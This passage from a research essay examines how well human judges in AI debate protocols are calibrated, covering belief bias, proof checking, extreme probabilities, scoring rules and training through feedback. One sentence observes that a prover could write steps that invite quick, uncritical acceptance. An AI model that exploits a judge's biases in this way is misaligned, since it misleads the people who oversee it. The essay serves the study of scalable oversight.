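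A few additions would help identify the cause of any errors. If half the judges see a subclaim and the other half see its negation, the researchers can measure any bias towards answering yes. Asking some judges about the same subclaim after a delay would help separate random error from bias. A further group could answer only yes or no, as the protocol requires.

The number of subclaims an experiment needs depends on how small an error matters. Suppose judges give a probability of 0.9 to a set of independent subclaims, and about 90% of them are true. Estimating that percentage to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 subclaims. Estimating it to within 1/64, the size of the honest payoff in the earlier example, takes about 1,400. If each argument supplied five subclaims whose truth was modestly correlated (a correlation of 0.2), the same precision would take about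 2,500. Asking more judges about the same subclaims would average out the judges' random errors, but it would not substitute for more subclaims, because each one is true or false however many people judge it.

If each session took 11 minutes, as in the COVID-19 experiment, 1,400 sessions would take about 260 hours of judging. That would cover only one condition and one level of stated probability, and levels near 0.5 would need nearly three times as many subclaims. A more realistic first experiment could look for errors of 5 or 10 points on the subclaims a prover selects, which would already be several times the honest payoff.

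## Confidence that a step of reasoning is valid

A judge can be right about every subclaim and still be wrong about the claim the subclaims are meant to support. In the warehouse case, all four subclaims could be true and the fire could still have started in a heater plugged in beside the panel. When a false claim rests only on true subclaims, the error is in the step from the subclaims to the claim. Judges therefore have to assess both whether a statement is true and whether it follows from what came before.

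The answers can differ. Suppose the investigator argues:

- The panel can have started the fire only if it was carrying current.
- It was carrying current.
- Therefore the panel started the fire.

The premises and the conclusion may all be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a live panel doesn't necessarily start a fire. A step is strictly valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are. In most steps outside mathematics, the premises only make the conclusion more probable.

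In prover-estimator debate, a rule agreed in advance replaces the judge's opinion about how subclaims combine. But the last question, which a person answers, could still be about whether a step is valid, such as whether line 4 of a proof follows from line 3.

### Belief bias

Much of the research uses syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, the syllogism "All painkillers have side effects, aspirin has side effects, so aspirin is a painkiller" is invalid. The mistake is easy to miss because the premises and conclusion are all true, but it is obvious when the same argument is made about chemotherapy. Belief bias is the tendency to accept or reject an inference based on whether its conclusion is believable.

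In one experiment, the following shares of people accepted each kind of syllogism as valid.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 96% | 66% |
| Invalid | 66% | 46% |

Believable conclusions and valid reasoning each raised acceptance of an argument by an average of 25 percentage points, so people accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions as often as valid arguments for unbelievable ones.

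Only 34% of people correctly judged the invalid arguments with believable conclusions to be invalid. If the whole group had stated their confidence in the choice format, they would have been overconfident by at least 16 percentage points on average, because the lowest possible answer in that format is 0.5.

Suppose the final question in the earlier two-round example of prover-estimator debate is whether such an argument is valid. An estimator that correctly gives this a probability of 0 loses 0.66 on average, more than 40 times the honest payoff of 1/64. A majority vote would make this worse, because if each judge has a 66% chance of accepting the argument, a panel of five accepts it about 78% of the time.

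Even when people are told whether to judge an argument's validity or the truth of its conclusion, one judgement can still affect the other. Thompson et al. (2018) had 112 people judge deductive problems either by logic or by what they believed. When the two conflicted, people with high cognitive capacity were better at judging by logic than by belief, and people with low capacity were better at judging by belief. The same pattern appeared when 224 people judged by statistics or by stereotypes, whether or not they had a strict deadline. A person who reasons well might therefore doubt a true statement because the argument for it is bad, while a weaker reasoner might accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true.

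One explanation of belief bias is that people first react to whether the conclusion is believable and sometimes correct themselves through slower logical analysis. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, tested this against the idea that people respond to logic and belief in parallel, and their evidence favoured the parallel account. If that is right, giving a judge more time may not remove the bias.

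### Confidence and the feeling of rightness

People's confidence in their answers to syllogisms correlates only weakly with their accuracy. Bajšanski, Žauhar and Valerjev (2019), in *Confidence judgments in syllogistic reasoning*, found this in two experiments. In the first, people evaluated 24 syllogisms, and in the second they drew their own conclusions from 64 pairs of premises.

In another pair of experiments, people judged each syllogism quickly and then again after further thought, rating their confidence both times. Confidence correlated weakly or not at all with accuracy. Extra time made people more confident but hardly more accurate. They were also more confident when the conclusion was believable or unbelievable than when it was neutral, although they were no more accurate with believable conclusions than with neutral ones. One interpretation is that people decide early, based on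 rough cues, and use the remaining time to justify the decision. This resembles the biased search for evidence that Koriat and colleagues proposed for general knowledge questions.

Confidence may still carry some information about whether an answer is right. Quayle and Ball (1997), in *Subjective confidence and the belief bias effect in syllogistic reasoning*, found that people were more confident in their answers to valid problems than to invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion was believable. In the table above, people judged 81% of the valid arguments correctly and 44% of the invalid ones. If Quayle and Ball's participants also did worse on invalid problems, they were more confident on the kind they got right more often.

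Part of a person's confidence forms before any deliberate checking. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) define the feeling of rightness as how right the first solution that comes to mind feels. They distinguish it from final confidence, the probability a person gives to their final answer being correct. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) had people give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. People tended to spend less time reconsidering answers that felt right.

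A person's confidence that a step is valid depends partly on how quickly they judge it. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), how quickly people produced a first answer reliably predicted how right it felt, both for inferences from "if" statements and for problems about base rates. Speed may be a reasonable cue to correctness when someone recalls a familiar fact. But a person can also accept an invalid step quickly because its conclusion is familiar, and will then be less likely to go back and find the mistake. A prover could exploit this by writing steps that invite a quick answer.

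Training can correct part of the problem. In one experiment, psychologists taught people that a valid conclusion must follow necessarily, and that the same premises can describe more than one situation. The training made people more accurate and better at estimating how well they had done overall, but it helped them less in telling which problems they were likely to get wrong. Yates described a similar result for feedback, which improved calibration but had little effect on resolution.

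### How students check proofs

Mathematical proofs resemble the arguments in a debate more than syllogisms do, because they are longer and leave more for the reader to fill in. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates in a course on writing proofs. The students judged four arguments that earlier students had written for the theorem that if $n^2$ is a multiple of 3, then $n$ is a multiple of 3.

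- The first splits the problem into odd and even numbers, a division with no bearing on multiples of 3, and contains several errors in algebra.
- The second is a proof. It shows that if $n$ is one or two more than a multiple of 3, $n^2$ cannot be a multiple of 3.
- The third goes from $n \times n = 3x$ straight to the conclusion that 3 divides $n$, without giving a reason.
- The fourth assumes that $n$ is a multiple of 3 and shows that $n^2$ is too, which is the converse of the theorem.

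Knowing that the theorem is true could not help the students tell the good argument from the bad ones. Of their 32 first verdicts, 15 were right, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure", so 65% of the definite verdicts were right. Only two students were right at first about the fourth argument. One of the other students "liked it" and said she could "see it better than the rest". Selden and Selden concluded that the students often judged an argument by whether it gave them a feeling of understanding.

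By the end of the interviews, when "unsure" was no longer an option, 26 of the 32 verdicts (81%) were right. One student read the fourth argument aloud and called it a proof. After several questions from the interviewer and 30 seconds of silent concentration, she decided it was not a proof, then saw that it began in the wrong place.

In the syllogism experiments, by contrast, extra time did little for accuracy. The interviewer may explain the difference. She taught the students' course, answered their questions about how proofs work, and asked them questions such as where a symbol had come from. An opponent in a debate could ask a judge similar questions. But the study had no comparison group of students who reread the arguments alone, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the questions.

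The students said that they read proofs step by step and made sure that everything had support, yet they mostly caught errors of detail and missed faults in the structure. In 2014, Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil described a related problem, the illusion of argument justification, in which people overrate how well they can justify a position. A judge could have the same illusion about a step that seems obvious. Asking the judge to write down why the step follows, before stating a probability, might expose the illusion.

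### How mathematicians check proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two others to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England. The fifth argument derives the integral of $1/x$ by taking a limit of the rule for other powers of $x$. The sixth is an attempted proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It relies on the false statement that every number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3.

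| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Odd and even cases | 0 | 9 |
| 2. One or two more than a multiple of 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Missing reason | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Converse | 0 | 11 |
| 5. Integral of 1/*x* | 6 | 11 |
| 6. Primes | 0 | 8 |

Every mathematician rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes (1, 4 and 6), whereas the students accepted them about half the time. But the mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three. Five rejected the second argument, which Selden and Selden considered a proof, and five accepted the third, which Selden and Selden did not. Weber (2008) had found less disagreement among eight mathematicians who judged the four arguments about multiples of 3. They were unanimous on two, and one or two dissented on each of the others.

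The third argument shows how such a disagreement can arise from different views of what the reader may take for granted. The step relies on an unstated but well-known theorem that if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. A reader who supplies this theorem can accept the step, but one who thinks the theorem is too close to what the argument is supposed to prove will reject it.

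Inglis and Alcock also tracked readers' eye movements. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, and mathematicians spent 45%. Mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often than students did, which suggests that they were working out the unstated reason connecting one line to the next. If a proof stated more of these reasons, readers would only have to evaluate them, though Inglis and Alcock warn that readers may engage less with a text that leaves them nothing to work out. A debate could require the prover to state the reason for each step as a separate subclaim, so that the other side could dispute it.

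### When experts disagree

The mathematicians might have disagreed because some missed an error, or because they had different standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about a single argument from undergraduate calculus, and they also disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. This points to different standards, since people who had merely missed an error would probably have changed their verdict when shown it.

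Mathematicians who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, though their greater confidence does not mean they were right. They might have been more confident because a person who rejects an argument can point to a particular fault, while a person who accepts it can only report having found none.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently.

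A researcher has to choose a standard of validity before measuring calibration on contested steps. A mathematician who is 90% sure that the calculus argument is valid may be well calibrated by one standard and overconfident by another. This is less of a problem in doubly-efficient debate, because the debater only has to predict the share of raters who would say yes. The theory of prover-estimator debate assumes a correct answer, so judges would need instructions on which assumptions a step may rely on without proof.

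### Grading proofs by AI systems

Experts now face the same choice of standard when they check AI systems' mathematics. In 2026 First Proof, a project run by mathematicians to test AI systems on research mathematics, paid experts to grade AI solutions to its second batch of problems. According to Scientific American, the graders met at Harvard and did in two days a review that typically takes half a year or more. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, a standard that mathematics journals commonly use. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, who conceived the project, told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

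These grades apply to whole solutions. A solution can be basically correct even though one of its steps does not follow as written, so a grader could reasonably be more confident that the solution is basically correct than that every step is valid. Multiplying the grader's probabilities for the steps would then underestimate the chance that the solution passes. To learn how well graders are calibrated on steps, the organisers of such a review could ask them for the probability that each step is valid and specify whether an easily repaired flaw counts as an error.

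### From facts to inferences

A judge's good record on factual questions is weak evidence that they will be calibrated on inferences, because a cue that works for facts can mislead about inferences. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that calibration depends on knowing how often a cue points to the right answer. Believability can be a good cue to whether a statement is true, but it is a poor cue to whether the statement follows from the premises.

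Suppose a judge considers 100 steps with believable conclusions. Ninety of the conclusions are true, but only 60 of the steps are valid. If the judge relies on believability and gives a probability of 0.9 that each conclusion is true and 0.9 that each step is valid, the judgements are perfectly calibrated for truth but 30 percentage points too high for validity.

The two kinds of calibration need separate tests. A test of strict validity is fairly easy to build, because logic determines the right answers. Researchers can write as many syllogisms as they need, and computers can check mathematical proofs that have been translated into a formal language. The test should include many invalid steps with true conclusions, since these distinguish judges who follow the reasoning from those who only recognise that the conclusion is true. Comparing each judge's overconfidence on such steps with their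 overconfidence on factual questions would show how well one predicts the other.

Confidence in a non-deductive step is harder to score. If the investigator argues that the panel probably started the fire because it was live and the charring was deepest behind it, no rule of logic gives the right probability. A researcher would need records of many fires with those two features and a count of how many started in the panel.

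## Probabilities near zero and one

Small differences between high probabilities matter in a long argument. If an argument depends on 20 independent steps, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them hold is 0.82. With a probability of 0.95 per step, it falls to 0.36. For the whole argument to reach 0.95, each step needs a probability of about 0.997, or roughly one error in 390 steps.

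High step probabilities also narrow the possible range of the argument's probability when nobody knows whether the steps are independent. With 20 steps at 0.99, the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed 20 × 0.01, or 0.20. The argument's probability therefore lies between 0.80 and 0.99, however the errors are related. With 20 steps at 0.95, it could be anything from 0 to 0.95.

### Errors at stated certainty

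Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in 1977 that when people said they were certain of an answer, they were wrong about 20% of the time. People were willing to bet money on these answers, so they were probably not just using "certain" loosely. Someone who is certain should be willing, for example, to risk £50 to win £1, but if they were right only 80% of the time, they would lose an average of £9.20 per bet.

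Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found a similar problem in more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Each official gave the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about international affairs was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most answered in percentages, but some used the verbal scale of the US intelligence agencies.

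| Answer | How often the official was wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | more than 25% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 10% | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 32% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

Here an answer above 50% counts as wrong if the statement was false, and an answer below 50% counts as wrong if it was true. The officials were right more often when they claimed certainty than when they said 90%, so their certainty did carry some information. But an error rate of one in four is far too high for an argument with many steps.

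These were quick, intuitive answers to survey questions, and a judge who checks each step of an argument carefully may do much better. But if even 2% of the steps a judge calls certain are wrong, the probability that 20 such independent steps are all true is 0.67, not 1. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which collected nearly a million forecasts about international politics, were less overconfident than the officials. According to Friedman, events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. At that rate, 20 independent steps each given a probability of 0.95 would all be true only 4% of the time, compared with the 36% that the stated probabilities imply.

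The officials were also more reliable when they confidently rejected a statement than when they confidently accepted one. To check whether the choice of statements explained this, Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its reverse. For example, some were told that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others that ISIS had killed more, and each group judged the probability that its statement was true. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110% on average, and they exceeded 100% on 244 of them. The officials therefore leaned towards accepting whatever statement they saw. A judge with the same habit would be too ready to accept the steps of an argument, and asking for the chance that a step fails could help reveal this.

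### Distortion on the log-odds scale

The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 is only 0.009 in probability, but it is 2.3 in log-odds, slightly more than the difference between 0.5 and 0.9. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 takes evidence about ten times as likely when the step is sound as when it is not.

Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, argue that people distort probabilities in similar ways in a wide variety of tasks, including decisions, perception and movement. In their model, the log-odds of the perceived probability change in a straight line with the log-odds of the true one:

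$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\gamma\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+(1-\gamma)\,\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p$ is the true probability, $\hat p$ is the perceived one, and $p_0$ is the value of $p$ that a person perceives correctly. The person perceives other probabilities as closer to $p_0$ than they are if γ is below 1, and as further away if γ is above 1.

Suppose γ = 0.6 and $p_0$ = 0.4. A true probability of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 2.76, and the second term subtracts 0.16. The result, 2.60, corresponds to a perceived probability of 0.93. In the same way, 0.01 becomes 0.05. Somebody who multiplied the perceived probabilities of 20 independent steps, each with a true probability of 0.99, would give the argument a probability below 0.25 instead of 0.82.

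*Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 22 people watched a series of displays and reported the relative frequency shown in the last one. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, which corresponds to a γ below 1, but a few did the opposite.

The random error that Erev and colleagues described can produce both this pattern and the finding that people's stated probabilities are too extreme, even though the two seem to conflict. The tasks also differ, because people see the frequency in a display but have to rely on memory in a quiz.

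Neither pattern therefore shows whether a particular judge's 0.99 should be raised or lowered. Deciding that requires a record of the judge's earlier answers, and even then, applying the same correction to every kind of question can do harm. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, which concerns AI forecasters, warns that such a correction can pull well-calibrated extreme predictions too far towards the middle.

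There may also be a limit to how extreme a probability people can represent. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* proposes that people use an internal log-odds scale with a limited range. If somebody's scale ended at log-odds of 4.6, or a probability of about 0.99, they would treat 0.999 and 0.9999 as if both were 0.99, and asking for more decimal places would reveal nothing. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) instead explains the distortion by how precisely people encode probabilities. It predicts that they devote more of their limited resources to probabilities near 0 and 1 than to those in the middle. If so, people might be able to distinguish probabilities near 0 and 1 more finely than their usual round numbers suggest.

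### Rounding and "fifty-fifty"

Rounding can change the apparent strength of a long argument even when the judge's beliefs are accurate. Suppose a judge rounds to the nearest 0.05. If an argument has twenty independent steps, each with probability 0.97, the true probability that all hold is 0.54, but the judge reports 0.95 for each step, which gives 0.36. If each step has probability 0.98, the true probability is 0.67, but the judge reports 1 for each step, so the argument appears certain. The error of 0.02 from rounding a single 0.98 up to 1 is also larger than the honest payoff of 1/64 in the earlier two-round example of prover-estimator debate.

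People who answer 50% may mean "fifty-fifty", an expression for having no idea, rather than a probability. Surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, have found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this excess to questions that let people supply any number, which some people apparently answered with 50% in this sense. The excess disappeared when the researchers offered a scale with explicit options.

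If a judge has no information that favours a statement or its denial, 0.5 can be a sensible probability. But somebody who knows only that a disease is rare should put their own risk of it far below 0.5. Similarly, if most steps of a certain kind are sound, a judge who knows nothing else about one of them should put its probability above 0.5. Suppose a judge gives 0.99 to 17 of an argument's 20 independent steps and 0.5 to the other three, meaning "I don't know". Multiplying these gives the argument a probability of about 0.11. If those three steps also had a 0.99 chance of being sound, the correct figure would be 0.82.

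Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, proposed correcting for excess 50% answers by estimating how many there are and spreading them over the rest of the scale. This can improve the distribution of answers from a large group, but it cannot reveal what one judge believes about one step. A separate "don't know" option would at least show which steps need another judge.

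### Scales for small probabilities

The response scale affects how often people give extreme or round answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly assigned 5,366 people in the Netherlands to three ways of answering 18 questions, mostly about their health. Some typed a number from 0 to 100, some clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%, and some clicked on the line and then refined their answer under a magnifier that enlarged the half percentage point on either side.

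When answers were rounded to whole percentages, 0%, 50% and 100% made up 32% of typed answers, 15% of answers on the plain line and 20% of answers on the scale with the magnifier. The plain line lowered the share of 0% answers by 9 percentage points, and the magnifier by 4. The scales helped people with weak number skills most.

Some of this reduction may come from imprecise clicking. A person who means 50% can easily click 48% or 51%. The magnifier lets them adjust the answer, which may be why people gave more round answers with it than with the plain line. Others may still mean "I don't know" but pick another number. According to Bruine de Bruin and Carman, earlier comparisons suggest that people who type 50% to express uncertainty are likely to choose any number when they see a line. Their uncertainty would then be harder to spot, and some of them would appear to hold extreme beliefs.

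The researchers tested whether the answers were valid by comparing them with other facts about the respondents. For instance, they checked whether older people and those with serious health problems gave themselves a higher chance of dying within ten years. The three formats did about equally well, and where they differed, the visual scales were slightly better. Respondents rated the survey highest when it used the plain line, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend that format over the other two.

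This test provides little evidence about accuracy near 0 or 1. The correlations were the same whether the researchers used the exact answers or rounded them to whole percentages, so they cannot show that an answer of 0.2% meant something different from 0.4%. They also cannot show calibration, because dividing everybody's answers by ten would leave the correlations unchanged.

*Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance* provides stronger evidence that people can distinguish very small probabilities. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) asked people for their chances of catching swine flu and of dying if they caught it. People who answered between 0% and 1% then got a follow-up question with more options in that range. This reduced the number of 0% answers, and the revised answers better predicted people's attitudes and reported behaviour. Some people who say 0% therefore have a small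 nonzero probability in mind, though predicting their attitudes does not show that the probability is right.

An earlier scale magnified the range from 0% to 1% for everybody. *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) criticised that scale for pushing answers towards low probabilities, a problem the follow-up question avoids.

One could apply the two-step method to a step that is almost certainly sound by asking for the chance that it is wrong. A judge who would otherwise say 100% might then answer 0.2%. One could also ask for odds, such as 1 in 500, but the format can change the answer. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, recalled being surprised by how much answers to a public survey depended on whether it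 asked for probabilities or odds. The employee expected a smaller effect on forecasters with unusually accurate records. When two formats produce different answers, one can tell which is better calibrated only by checking outcomes, and confirming an error rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent subclaims without an error.

### Penalties for confident mistakes

A mistake at 0.999 gets almost the same Brier score as one at 0.99, but a clearly worse logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave to what turned out to be true, so lower is better, as with the Brier score.

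| Stated probability | Brier score if true | Brier score if false | Logarithmic score if true | Logarithmic score if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Suppose 99% of a large set of steps are sound. A judge who gives each step a probability of 0.99 has an average Brier score of 0.00990. A judge who gives each 0.999 scores 0.00998, which is less than 1% worse. Their average logarithmic scores are 0.056 and 0.070, so by that measure the second judge is 25% worse. For an argument with 20 independent steps, the second judge's answers imply a probability of 0.98 that every step is sound, when the right figure is 0.82. A judge could therefore have an excellent Brier score on single steps and still be badly wrong about long arguments.

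The logarithmic score suits long arguments because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If a judge gives 0.99 to each of 20 steps and all of them are sound, the scores on the steps add up to 0.20. The judge would get the same score for giving the whole argument a probability of 0.82, which is the product of the 20 probabilities.

Under the logarithmic score, a judge who gives a probability of 1 to a false step gets an infinitely bad average, however good the other answers are and even if the 1 was a typing error. A common precaution is to cap the probabilities, for example by changing anything above 0.99 to 0.99. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, lists capping among the adjustments worth making to AI systems' forecasts. Capping is sensible for separate forecasts, where it worsens the score only slightly when the forecaster is right. It is less suitable for probabilities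 that someone will later multiply. If an argument has twenty independent steps, each with a probability of 0.9999, the whole argument has a probability of 0.998, but capping each step at 0.99 would reduce that to 0.82.

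## Which judges are calibrated: expertise, feedback and thinking style

According to the 1981 edition of the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues, weather forecasters are quite well calibrated, but most other people are poorly calibrated and act as if they could distinguish much finer degrees of uncertainty than they can. A common explanation is that forecasters get quick, clear feedback on a long series of similar forecasts. If feedback matters more than knowledge of the subject, a developer could train almost anybody to be a calibrated judge of subclaims. If knowledge or thinking style matters more, the developer would have to look for the right people.

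### Weather, bridge and medicine

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described US programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. They concluded that weather forecasters can make such forecasts reliably, which in meteorology means that the probabilities are calibrated. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow finds out within a day or so whether it rained, and may make the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year.

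Knowing about the weather doesn't by itself make a forecaster well calibrated, since the forecasters in Brier's 1950 table were far too confident when they said rain was likely. But the table is small, and forecasting methods have improved since, so we can't tell from it whether later forecasters did better because of feedback.

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) lists meteorologists, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as groups with excellent calibration, and points out that all three get timely feedback. A hand of bridge takes a few minutes and ends with a definite result. The evidence on bridge comes from a 1987 study by Gideon Keren, in which expertise improved players' forecasts. Experienced players have had more feedback than beginners, but they also know more about the game, so comparing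 the two groups cannot separate the effects of feedback and knowledge.

Physicians at an outpatient clinic were less well calibrated. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) found that the physicians overestimated their patients' chances of having pneumonia. Yet they were sensitive to how well different symptoms predicted the disease, and they appeared to take proper account of how common it was. They therefore seem to have known which patients were more likely to be ill.

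A physician's feedback is also less complete than a weather forecaster's. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski reports that physicians were more likely to order X-rays for patients they already thought were likely to have pneumonia. Suppose a physician X-rays all the patients given a probability of 0.4 or more, and no others. The X-rays will show whether those probabilities were accurate, but the physician may never learn how many of the patients given 0.1 had pneumonia.

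A lack of this kind of feedback does not explain why physicians overestimate the probability of pneumonia, because the X-rays would show that fewer than 80% of the patients given a probability of 0.8 had it. But a physician would notice this only by keeping count. Physicians may also state a higher probability than they believe because they think missing a case is worse than a false alarm.

### Intelligence analysts

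Some intelligence analysts are well calibrated without much feedback, which is a problem for the feedback explanation. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. For about six years, the analysts put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. For example, they gave a probability of 1/10 that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two outside experts later determined the outcomes. Intelligence organisations seldom keep this kind of record, so the analysts could not systematically learn how accurate they were.

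The analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of the 1,514 forecasts that Mandel and Barnes could score. The Brier score was 0.074, which is the outcome variance (0.240) minus the resolution (0.182) plus the calibration error (0.016). The resolution was 76% of the maximum possible, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock.

A calibration error of 0.016 corresponds to a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between the stated probability and the share of events that occurred. Mandel and Barnes regard this as very good, though it is not far below the gap of at least 15 points for the judges in the COVID-19 debates. The analysts were mostly too cautious, and their probabilities were on average about 8 points too close to 0.5.

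They were also more underconfident on harder forecasts (by a median of 11 points) than on easier ones (4 points), the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect. They were more cautious when a forecast mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains this pattern, because analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, and know that a confident mistake on an important question will have serious consequences. By contrast, Tetlock's experts, who were overconfident, knew that researchers would analyse their forecasts anonymously.

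The results don't show that the individual analysts were well calibrated, because a manager reviewed each forecast and the analyst normally consulted other experts and officials while drafting it. A judge who answers alone wouldn't have this help.

Some of the forecasts may also have been easier than they looked, because the analysts may have succeeded by expecting little to change. The forecast of 1/10 for a war predicts continuity, and so does a forecast of 9/10 that distrust would prevent a closer alliance. The analysts could not have succeeded by always saying yes or always saying no, since an outcome variance of 0.240 means that about 40% or 60% of the forecast events happened. Experts rated each forecast as easier or harder, and the analysts did well on both kinds, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.966 for the easier ones and 0.913 for the harder ones.

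Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with unclear outcomes and forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to turn into numbers. Adding the unclear outcomes, scored as partly true or unknown, raises the Brier score to 0.090. Adding the vague forecasts, scored as 0.5, raises it to 0.097. Both scores are still good. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes translated expressions such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

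### How much feedback explains

People can be fairly well calibrated without systematic feedback, as the analysts were. The students at Konstanz received no feedback, yet their average confidence on random city pairs almost exactly matched their accuracy. They had presumably learned from ordinary life how far to trust their cues. Systematic feedback may still be the most dependable way to learn how often a cue is right.

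Accountability is not a complete explanation either. Kelly and Mandel expected Canadian analysts to be overconfident on an anonymous quiz about city populations, because they would not have to defend their answers. But on true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident even before training. They also got 80% right, and people are often underconfident on questions that easy, so the result doesn't rule out a role for accountability in their everyday work.

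Professions differ in many ways besides feedback and accountability. A weather forecaster judges one kind of event, defined the same way each time, so lessons from past forecasts apply to the next one. A judge in an AI debate might assess a line of computer code and then a clinical trial. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers have to give it to some people and withhold it from others.

### Outcomes, charts and lessons

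From outcome feedback, a judge learns whether each claim was true. Performance feedback summarises many judgements, for example with a calibration curve and a comment such as "when you say 0.9, you are right 75% of the time". Psychologists also use the term "environmental feedback" for teaching the judge about the subject, such as which symptoms go with pneumonia.

Outcome feedback is hard to learn from without a written record. Suppose a judge says 0.9 for subclaims that are true only 80% of the time. On average, two in ten of these subclaims will be false instead of one, a difference few people would notice. A chart of 200 answers makes the same error obvious. Kelly and Mandel reviewed earlier research and found mixed results for outcome feedback. In some studies it improved calibration, and in one of these, adding performance feedback brought no further improvement. In other studies, outcome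 feedback made people underconfident instead of overconfident or led them to believe they had known the answer all along.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested intensive performance feedback. People answered 200 general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session they saw their calibration curve and scores, and discussed them with the experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, but nearly all of the improvement came between the first and second sessions. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

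Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared outcome feedback with several kinds of performance feedback. People made 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions. Feedback on calibration made them better calibrated, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but didn't change their resolution, which is how well their forecasts separated winners from losers. Feedback on resolution did not improve any measure. This makes sense, because telling people that their resolution is poor doesn't give them any information about football that would help them improve it.

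One study, by Sharp and colleagues in 1988, found the opposite, that feedback improved resolution but not calibration. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, think this was an artefact. Sharp and colleagues excluded unanswered questions, which left few answers per person. People who know they will be evaluated may also use more distinct probabilities, which raises measured resolution even when they are no better at telling true from false.

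Stone and Opel then tested performance feedback and teaching in a single experiment. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. After the first 100 slides, some students spent two to five minutes going over their own calibration curve with an experimenter, who warned them in particular against extreme answers. Others heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third group did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged another 100 slides. The table gives each group's averages, converted to the choice format.

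| Slides and training | Right answers, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
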